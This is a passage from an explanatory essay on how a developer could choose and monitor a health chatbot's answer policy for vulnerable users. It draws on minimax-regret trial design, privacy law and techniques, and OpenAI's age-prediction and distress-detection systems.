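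In the extreme case, the trial records an attribute such as exact body weight, which no two people share. No participant is then exactly like any future user, so under minimax regret every user gets A or B with equal probability, whatever the trial found. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, explains that the maximum regret therefore stays constant no matter how many people take part.

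Stoye considers this result pathological and thinks it undermines Manski's criticism of current practice. The argument, which Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, is that medical researchers might want to know whether a treatment's effect varies by race, but they would hardly ignore everything learned from white patients when treating Black patients unless their samples were extremely large. Manski's small sample sizes came from comparing limits. The exact result is that choosing separately minimizes the maximum regret even in smaller samples, which makes the criterion look less sensible.

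The trouble comes from assuming that groups could differ without limit. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) assumes a limit on how much an attribute can change the success rate under each policy. Minimax regret ignores the attribute and pools everyone if the limit is low enough, and treats the groups separately if it is high enough. Both thresholds fall in proportion to one over the square root of the trial's size, so a larger trial justifies taking smaller differences into account.

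Between the two thresholds, the exact rule is unknown. Ishihara and Kurisu propose *shrinkage*, which moves each group's estimate partway towards the average over all groups and then chooses by the sign of the result. The estimate moves further when the groups can differ less or when the group's own results are noisier.

A simplified version for the chatbot treats the second trial as if it were the first. Suppose the trial has 10 vulnerable users per policy and enough other users to measure the policy's effect on those other users exactly. Suppose also that the effect on vulnerable users differs from the effect on other users by at most 10 points.

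| Rule for vulnerable users | Largest expected group regret |
| --- | --- |
| Use whatever is better for other users | 10 points |
| Use only the results for vulnerable users | 3.8 points |
| Give equal weight to both | 3.3 points |

The first rule does worst when B helps other users very slightly and harms vulnerable ones by almost 10 points. It would beat the second rule only if B's effects on the two groups could differ by less than 3.8 points, or by less than 1.2 points with 100 vulnerable people per policy. Few developers could justify assuming such a small difference for vulnerable users. The assumption is reasonable for an attribute such as the type of phone people use, so in that case the developer should pool.

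The developer can also use detailed attributes by choosing only among simple rules. Tetenov describes this approach, with examples such as rules that offer a treatment to everybody above certain cutoffs. Public policies often have to be simple so that people can understand them. In data from a US job-training program with 11,204 adult applicants, offering training to everyone raised earnings by an estimated $1,157 per applicant over 30 months. The best rule with one cutoff for education and one for previous earnings would have offered training to 93% of applicants, for an estimated gain of $1,277. A much more flexible rule would have offered it to 82%, for an estimated $1,867. The flexible rule may be better, but it can also fit chance patterns more easily, so the developer should test such a rule on participants whose results were not used to design it.

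### Searching many subgroups for effects

Chance patterns are more likely to mislead a developer who records many attributes and searches them for groups that B harms. Suppose A and B are equally good in each of 20 separate groups. If the developer tests every group at the two-sided 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show statistically significant harm from B.

Dropping the significance test does not solve this. Suppose B is 5 points better in all 20 groups, and each group has 100 people per policy. About five of the groups will appear to do better under A, so a developer that chooses separately for each group loses 1.2 points on average. A developer that pools all 2,000 people per policy will almost certainly choose B for everyone, and its average loss will be close to zero. Choosing separately still keeps each group's expected regret within the earlier limit, but it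 loses the benefit of pooling groups that turn out to be alike.

Before the trial, the developer should write down which few attributes it will use to choose policies and why it expects them to matter. It can still search the rest of the data, but should treat what it finds as a reason to run another trial.

If the developer plans to report many groups, it also needs more people in each. *Sample size planning for conditional counterfactual mean estimation* (Ruiz, 2024) covers groups that an algorithm finds in the data. The researcher sets a maximum margin of error and a minimum level of confidence that apply to all the groups at once. To estimate a single success rate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 97 people. To have the same confidence that all 40 rates (20 groups under two policies) are within 10 points, it needs about 261 people per group under each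 policy, using a simple correction. This standard is right for a published table of results, but the developer can choose a policy for one group with far fewer people.

### More participants or better measurement

These calculations assume that the trial records vulnerability correctly. A single question such as "Do you have a serious health condition?" will miss some vulnerable people and include some people who aren't vulnerable.

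Suppose a short questionnaire identifies 7 of every 10 vulnerable users and also flags one in 30 of the others. In the earlier case where detailed answers harm vulnerable users, 70% of vulnerable users do well under A and 10% under B. Among flagged users, 34% would do well under B, because 30% of them are not vulnerable. B would therefore appear 36 points worse than A in the flagged group, although the gap among vulnerable users is 60 points. Giving A to flagged users and B to the rest would raise the population mean from 82% to 85.6%, compared with 88% if the questionnaire made no mistakes. Adding participants would make these estimates more precise but would not recover the 2.4 points lost to the questionnaire's mistakes.

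Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples*, studies how to divide a fixed budget between the two. The planner can use attributes that are easy to record, such as age, and can also pay for an imperfect measure of a hidden trait. Including the measure is certain to reduce the largest possible regret if

variation in the effect due to the hidden trait > cost of learning a more complex rule + cost of measurement error

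where each term also carries a constant. The first cost shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. The second does not depend on the number of participants. If the planner averages t independent measurements of the same person, the typical error is at most

b + m/√t

where m is the random error in one measurement and b is the *bias*, the error that all the measurements share. Four measurements halve the random part but do nothing about the bias. If vulnerable users are ashamed of their debts, asking about them four times may produce the same wrong answer four times.

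The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the developer would not know all of its constants, so Opocher also tests different budgets on data from a trial with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. A randomly chosen third received a cash grant worth about $100. The hidden trait was business skill, which the researchers measured by asking owners to rank others in their local group. Opocher repeatedly uses one part of the data to choose who should get a grant and another part to estimate the resulting profits.

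With the full sample, adding the rankings to age and education raised average profits by 3%. It also reduced how often the chosen rule did worse than giving no grants, from 22% of repetitions to 14%. Opocher then assumed that each participant cost $0.75 and each ranking another $0.25.

| Budget | Best number of rankers per owner | Participants | Gain in average profits over using no rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
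| $600 | 2 | 480 | 2% |
| $800 | 2 | 640 | 3% |
| $1,000 | 4 | 571 | 3% |
| $1,200 | 4 | 685 | 4% |

With a small budget, it was therefore better to use two rankers than four or five and spend the savings on more participants. Even at the smallest budget, some measurement was better than none. When Opocher made a ranking cost more than another participant, two rankers were best at every budget.

The comparison is less informative at larger budgets because at most 794 participants were available for choosing the rule. With $1,000, a planner who skipped the rankings could have afforded about 1,333 people, but had to leave part of the budget unspent, which may make measurement look better than it is. Only 37 owners had five rankers, so there is little evidence on whether a fifth ranker is worth paying for.

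The chatbot developer's costs will differ, but it can run the same kind of test in a pilot. For example, it could ask a few hundred participants both a single question and a longer questionnaire, then compare the policies it would choose based on each.

### What EU law allows

A developer with participants in the European Union must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing *special categories* of personal data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Debt and low income are not special categories, but the regulation's general rules still cover them. The developer must have a legal basis, collect no more than it needs and tell people what the data are for.

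Data can fall under Article 9 even if it doesn't contain the word "illness". In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A flag for users who have asked a chatbot about prescription drugs could well count too.

The most direct exception for a trial is explicit consent. The developer is already asking people to take part, so it can separately ask for permission to record their health and use it to compare results. They must be free to refuse and to withdraw later, and it would be hard to call consent free if people had to give it to keep using the chatbot. Another exception covers scientific research, but it requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, so it varies between countries.

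The EU's AI Act adds a narrower permission in Article 10(5), under which providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The GDPR still applies.

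This permission may not help the hypothetical developer. The act treats some medical devices and systems for emergency triage as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers health questions is not automatically high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to extend the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A developer that wants to rely on the permission should check which wording is in force when its trial begins, but it can use explicit consent under either wording.

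### Refusals and privacy

If the developer asks for consent to record attributes, some people will refuse. Refusing does less damage to the trial than dropping out, because the developer still sees the person's outcome. But the developer may not be able to tell which of the people who refused are vulnerable.

Suppose one in five vulnerable participants refuses to answer, and refusers are 10% of all participants, so 20% of the refusers are vulnerable. If between 20% and 80% of refusers do well under each policy, the developer can't learn anything from their results about the vulnerable ones among them. Suppose also that B does 20 points worse than A among the vulnerable people who did answer. The effect of B relative to A on all vulnerable users is then between −36 and +4 points. Using the minimax-regret formula, the developer would give B to 10% of vulnerable users, with a largest group regret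 of 3.6 points. The developer could be certain that B was worse for the whole group only if the difference among those who answered was more than 25 points.

The developer should ask about attributes before it assigns participants to policies. If it asks afterwards, people who did badly under B may be more willing to mention an illness, which would bias the comparison.

The developer can also make answering less risky. To choose a policy, it needs only the number of participants and the number of good outcomes for each group under each policy. An outside research organization could hold the individual answers and return just those totals. The questionnaire could also run on the participant's own device and send back only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", without the diagnosis or the amount of debt.

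*Randomized response* goes further, because nobody ever learns a participant's true answer. Each participant flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and let the second coin decide the answer. A vulnerable person then reports being vulnerable three quarters of the time, and anyone else one quarter of the time. In the example, 30% of participants would report being vulnerable, and only a quarter of those would be. The developer can still work out the success rate among vulnerable users as

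4.5 × (rate among those who report being vulnerable) − 3.5 × (rate among the rest)

The large multipliers also magnify chance errors, so the developer would need 8.5 times as many participants for the same precision. With 1,000 people per policy, the largest expected group regret would be about 3.5 points instead of 1.2. That is still far below 50 points, so randomized response may be worth using if it persuades many more of the vulnerable people to answer honestly.

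Publishing the results creates a separate privacy risk. If only 10 vulnerable people tried B, a reader who knows how nine of them fared could work out how the tenth did. Leaving small groups out of a table does not always hide their results. A company that reports 820 good outcomes among 1,000 participants and 738 among the 900 who are not vulnerable has also revealed that 82 of the 100 vulnerable participants did well.

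*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise to the published figures, so that no single person's outcome changes them much. At a common setting, the noise in a count of good outcomes has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. In a group of 100, this adds 1.4 percentage points of noise to a success rate that already has a standard error of up to 5 points. In a group of 10, it adds 14 points, nearly as much as the sampling error. The developer can use the exact totals to choose its policy and add noise only to the published totals.

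## Release the policy and decide whether to infer attributes

After a trial ends, the chatbot keeps answering health questions, and the developer can keep learning from the results. The developer can also start guessing which users are vulnerable from how they use the chatbot, but this is harder to justify.

### Revise the split as results come in

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a new disease, x-pox, that everyone catches and that kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves everybody or nobody, while one that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. If the disease arrives in two waves, splitting the first wave also shows which treatment works, so the agency can save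 everyone in the second.

*Adaptive diversification* applies this idea to any policy that a planner can revise. In each period, the planner splits people according to the minimax-regret formula, observes their outcomes, narrows the range of possible averages and calculates a new split. Manski's example is a school district that could add a summer program before high school. Without the program, students complete an average of 2.7 grades over the next four years. With it, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the district first gives the program to (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%, of students. A year later, 90% of the students who attended have completed a grade. The four-year average for all who attended must be at least 0.9, and at most 3.9 because the other 10% can complete no more than three grades.

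| Years since the start | Possible average with the program | Share of new students who get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 4 grades | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The district never asks one year's students to sacrifice for later ones, because each year it chooses the split that minimizes the largest regret given what it knows then.

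The method could work quickly for the developer whose trial left out the vulnerable 15% of users. The developer would release B to 84% of all users, this time including the vulnerable ones, and A to the other 16%. If the developer could measure outcomes for a random sample under each policy, it would soon know both population means and could give everyone the better policy.

An ordinary trial provides less information than adaptive diversification about the people a policy will affect. Manski notes that a company seeking approval for a drug typically gives it to two or three thousand volunteers, although millions may eventually take it. Trials are often short, so researchers may measure cholesterol when they want to know about heart attacks. Adaptive diversification draws on the whole population and follows the outcomes that matter for as long as they take to appear. But a chatbot's logs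 contain only what people typed, so the developer would still have to find out what happened to them afterwards.

### Start with a few users or with many

Software companies often release a change in stages, first to perhaps 1% or 5% of users and then to more if nothing goes wrong. If the company picks the early users at random, the staged release is also a randomized trial. If the company starts with employees or paying subscribers, the early users may not represent the rest, which is also the problem with a trial that people choose to join.

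Starting small limits the damage from a bad policy but delays the benefit of a good one. Suppose the developer above starts by giving B to 5% of users. If B is really 25.2 points better, the developer loses 23.9 points during this stage, compared with 4.0 points under the 84% split. If the developer needs only two weeks to learn which policy is better, the loss averaged over a year is 0.9 points for the small start and less than 0.2 for the split. The small start's loss is then reasonable to accept in order to catch a serious failure early. If outcomes take a year to appear, the loss could be almost 24 points for the whole year, which makes the case for giving B to more users much stronger.

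A small stage can be large enough to measure averages well. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so a 1% stage would include more than nine million people. But a small stage may not predict what happens at full scale. Manski warns that social interactions can make a large program turn out differently from a small experiment. For example, clinics might be able to handle referrals from 5% of the chatbot's users but not from all of them.

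Once everybody has the same policy, the developer can no longer compare A and B, and a new version of the underlying model could change how well either works. Keeping 1% of users on A would preserve the comparison and lower the mean by only 0.12 points if B's lead is 12 points. But medical ethics permits randomized trials only while nobody knows which treatment is better, and a developer that is sure about B would not meet that standard. The developer could restart the comparison whenever it changes the model, because it would again be unsure which policy is better.

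### More randomization does not reveal who benefits

Adaptive diversification resolves ambiguity only about quantities the developer can observe. If the developer splits all users at random and never links their outcomes to their attributes, ten years of data will only make the 70% and 82% estimates more precise, and the range for the vulnerable 10% will still be 0 to 100%.

The developer therefore needs some record of which outcomes belong to vulnerable users. It could ask users, as in the second trial, or build a *classifier*, here a model that uses people's past conversations to flag those who seem vulnerable.

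### A classifier that could help or harm

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others. Flagged users get A and everyone else gets B. Among 10,000 users, 1,000 are vulnerable and 9,000 are not, so the classifier flags

0.80 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 9,000 = 800 + 450 = 1,250

That is 12.5% of all users, and 800 of the 1,250, or 64%, are vulnerable.

If A works for every vulnerable user and B works for none, the other users succeed 66.7% of the time under A and 91.1% under B, as calculated earlier. Moving the 800 flagged vulnerable users from B to A adds 800 good outcomes. Moving the 450 users flagged by mistake loses 110, because their success rate falls by 24.4 points. The net gain is 690 good outcomes per 10,000 users, or 6.9 points.

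In the reverse case, B works for all vulnerable users and A works for none, while the other users succeed 77.8% of the time under A and 80% under B. Flagging then results in 800 fewer good outcomes among vulnerable users and 10 fewer among the others, which lowers the mean by 8.1 points. The table also includes the two milder cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Change among 800 flagged vulnerable users | Change among 450 other flagged users | Mean with flagging (82% without) |
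| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A works for all vulnerable users, B for none | +800 | −110 | 88.9% |
| Detailed answers harm the vulnerable | +480 | −90 | 85.9% |
| Referrals fail the vulnerable | −240 | −45 | 79.2% |
| B works for all vulnerable users, A for none | −800 | −10 | 73.9% |

These figures assume that flagged and unflagged users respond alike, both among vulnerable users and among the others. But a classifier might mostly flag the people with the most serious problems, who could respond differently.

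Even a perfect classifier would only make the cautious rule possible, with its range of 72% to 92%. The ambiguity would remain because identifying a user's attribute does not help until someone knows how that group responds.

But the developer could find out which policy suits flagged users better by randomly giving half of them A and half B, and recording the flag with each outcome. In the first case, flagged users would succeed 88% of the time under A and 33% under B. In the last case, the rates would be 28% and 93%. Even in the two milder cases, the rates would differ by more than 20 points, so the developer could almost certainly identify the better policy from the outcomes of about 100 flagged users per policy.

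### How OpenAI predicts age

Some developers already infer attributes. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on January 20 that ChatGPT would start estimating whether the user of each consumer account was under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and other patterns of use. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to what it considers the safer experience. YouTube has a similar system, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*.

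Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a separate version of ChatGPT if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they say they are between 13 and 17 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the current rules. The system may also consider the general topics a person discusses, and its prediction can override the date of birth they gave. Adults moved into the teen version can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI.

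OpenAI admits that the system makes mistakes. At times it classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version and considered proving their age an invasion of privacy. A 1% error rate among 800 million adults would affect 8 million people. Defaulting to the teen version in doubtful cases protects more minors but misclassifies more adults.

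The benefit also depends on how well the teen version works. OpenAI bases its protections on expert advice and research into child development, which is reasonable evidence for limiting sexual or violent content. The protections against self-harm look less reliable. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, which advises families about media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent, even when conversations lasted up to an hour. In these tests, the protection failed even though ChatGPT had the right attribute and a parent to contact. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) also covers the failure. At least one of the accounts was new, so the system may have had little history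 to use, but a real teenager in crisis might also have a new account.

### How OpenAI detects distress

OpenAI also looks for signs of mental distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common these signs are among people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
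| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The last column multiplies these shares by the number of users OpenAI reported four months later, so it is only a rough guide. Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when a condition is rare.

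False alarms also make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when the group it looks for is rare. If the hypothetical classifier, with the same error rates, looked for a group that made up 0.15% of users, only 2.3% of the people it flagged would belong to it. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 800 other users. Clinicians also sometimes disagree about the right answer. When OpenAI asked them whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

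OpenAI says an update to GPT-5, then its default model, reduced unsatisfactory responses in these three areas by 65% to 80%, judged against OpenAI's own descriptions of how the model should behave. This helps check whether a policy works as intended, but it does not show whether the people in distress fared better.

In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Consent makes the feature easier to defend, but it protects only people who sign up. Someone in crisis may struggle to set it up, according to Chatterjee's *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (2026).

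Human review is also hard to provide at this scale. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the messages it had to read.

### Should a developer profile users for safety?

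The best argument for profiling is that the alternatives leave some people without protection. A uniform policy can harm a minority even when its average outcome is good, and users do not reliably supply the facts that would make an answer safer. In the tests by Kempermann and colleagues, even five facts about a highly vulnerable client did not close the safety gap. If a chatbot remembers that a user asked about dialysis last month, most people would expect it to consider this when the user asks about painkillers today.

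Manski observes that treating people differently is often uncontroversial when there is reason to think they respond differently. Doctors routinely do this, but their patients usually know what the doctor has recorded and why. A chatbot user may not know that a classifier has labeled them vulnerable, or that this is why they keep getting referrals.

Inference can also reveal what people chose not to disclose. Once a company stores a label such as "probably in debt" or "probably ill", it could use the label for advertising, lose it in a data breach or have to give it to a court. Users who know the company makes such inferences may stop asking about embarrassing symptoms. The people who most need advice could then get less of it, and the classifier would have less information about them.

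Correcting a mistaken inference may require more personal information. An adult can prove their age with a passport, but no document proves that someone is not vulnerable. OpenAI tells people who do not want it to predict their age that they can email an objection or, where that option is available, verify their age through Persona, which may require a photograph of their face.

Age prediction is easier to defend than a general vulnerability flag, because adults mistaken for children can prove their age and people broadly agree that some material is unsuitable for children. The hypothetical developer has neither advantage. It should not make referrals permanent for flagged users until it has compared both policies among them, and it should ask for their consent before using their medical history in that comparison. A chatbot raises fewer objections if it responds to signs of danger within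 a conversation without attaching a lasting label to the account.

### Ask users, let them choose or write a better answer

Asking users about relevant attributes is often better than guessing them. Before answering a question about painkillers, the chatbot could ask whether the user has kidney disease or takes other medicines. The user knows what the chatbot is asking and can decline to answer. Doctors have already established that some painkillers are dangerous for people with kidney disease, so the developer does not need its own trial to show this. The chatbot can use that knowledge to adjust its advice, which may be better than either a referral or a standard detailed answer. But too many questions will drive some people away, and people who do not know they have kidney disease cannot report it.

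Letting users choose between a referral and a detailed answer respects their judgment, but the trial does not show how well they would choose. Manski makes this point about the Perry Preschool Project. If the government had offered preschool and let parents decide, the graduation rate could have been anything from 16% to 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot, where B might harm as many as 18% of users and help 30%, by the earlier calculation. If all of them chose the wrong policy, the success rate would be 52%, and if they all chose correctly, it would be 100%. The rate would be between 70% and 82% if people chose at random, or if B never harmed anyone. The Kenyan business owners who followed the wrong advice from their AI assistant are a reason not to assume that people will choose well. The developer could test whether they do by offering the choice to a random group of users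 and comparing their outcomes with those under A and B.

A third possibility is to write an answer that suits more people. It could begin with the danger signs that require urgent care, give the usual advice and then say who should not follow it. This requires no information about the user. But a longer answer may be less useful to users who are not vulnerable, and they outnumber vulnerable users nine to one. If the new answer lowered their success rate by one percentage point, it would have to raise the vulnerable users' rate by more than nine points to improve the average.

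### Decide in advance what would change the policy

After release, the developer will receive complaints and reports of serious incidents, and can also ask users to take a follow-up survey. Complaints are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret because the people who complain are not typical users. Complaints are more informative while users are randomly split between policies. If 84% of users have B and people are equally likely to complain about either policy, B should receive about 84% of complaints. A larger share would suggest a problem with B, even if news coverage had made everyone complain more.

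Complaints and incident reports are likely to favor referrals. If a detailed answer leads someone to take too much of a drug, a relative or doctor can send the conversation to the developer. If a user is referred but cannot get an appointment, the developer may never hear about it. A developer that responded only to reports would therefore drift towards policy A, whether or not it was better for users.

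A follow-up survey can correct this. The developer could invite a random sample of users, ask about their health before assigning a policy, and contact them a few weeks later to ask what happened. This links attributes to outcomes, but only for people who reply. Suppose policy A does 20 points better than B among vulnerable users who reply, but 40% of vulnerable users do not reply. By Kline and Tamer's formula, the effect of B on all vulnerable users could be anything from −52 to +28 points. With the same 20-point lead, more than 83% would have to reply before the developer could be certain that B was worse for them. The developer would do better to pay a few hundred people and pursue their replies than to show millions a survey that most will not answer.

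The developer should decide before release which results would make it change the policy. If it can recognize flagged users, it should follow up at least 100 of them under each policy and then give flagged users whichever policy did better. It doesn't need to wait for statistical significance, for the reasons given earlier. If it can't recognize them, the choice depends on how much weight it gives their outcomes. Suppose the survey shows that B is 60 points worse than A for vulnerable users and 20 points better for the rest. B has the better average, but the developer should give everyone A if it counts a vulnerable user's outcome more than three times as much as anyone else's.

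Serious incidents need a faster response. Suppose a group of users of this size normally produces two reports of serious harm a month. Six or more in one month would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so if that happens, the developer should suspend the policy for the type of request involved and investigate. Monthly checks would still have an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, which is tolerable if an investigation takes only a few days. A single death should prompt an investigation if the conversation shows that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, whatever the usual number of reports.

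A lack of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of 300 vulnerable people in the follow-up survey suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If 100,000 of a million users are vulnerable, a 1% rate would mean serious harm to 1,000 people.

The developer should also avoid reacting to every bad week. If A and B were equally good and the developer tested each week's new results at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. For ordinary outcomes, it should combine results over time and review them on dates chosen in advance. It should hold an extra review whenever it changes the model, because earlier results may no longer apply.
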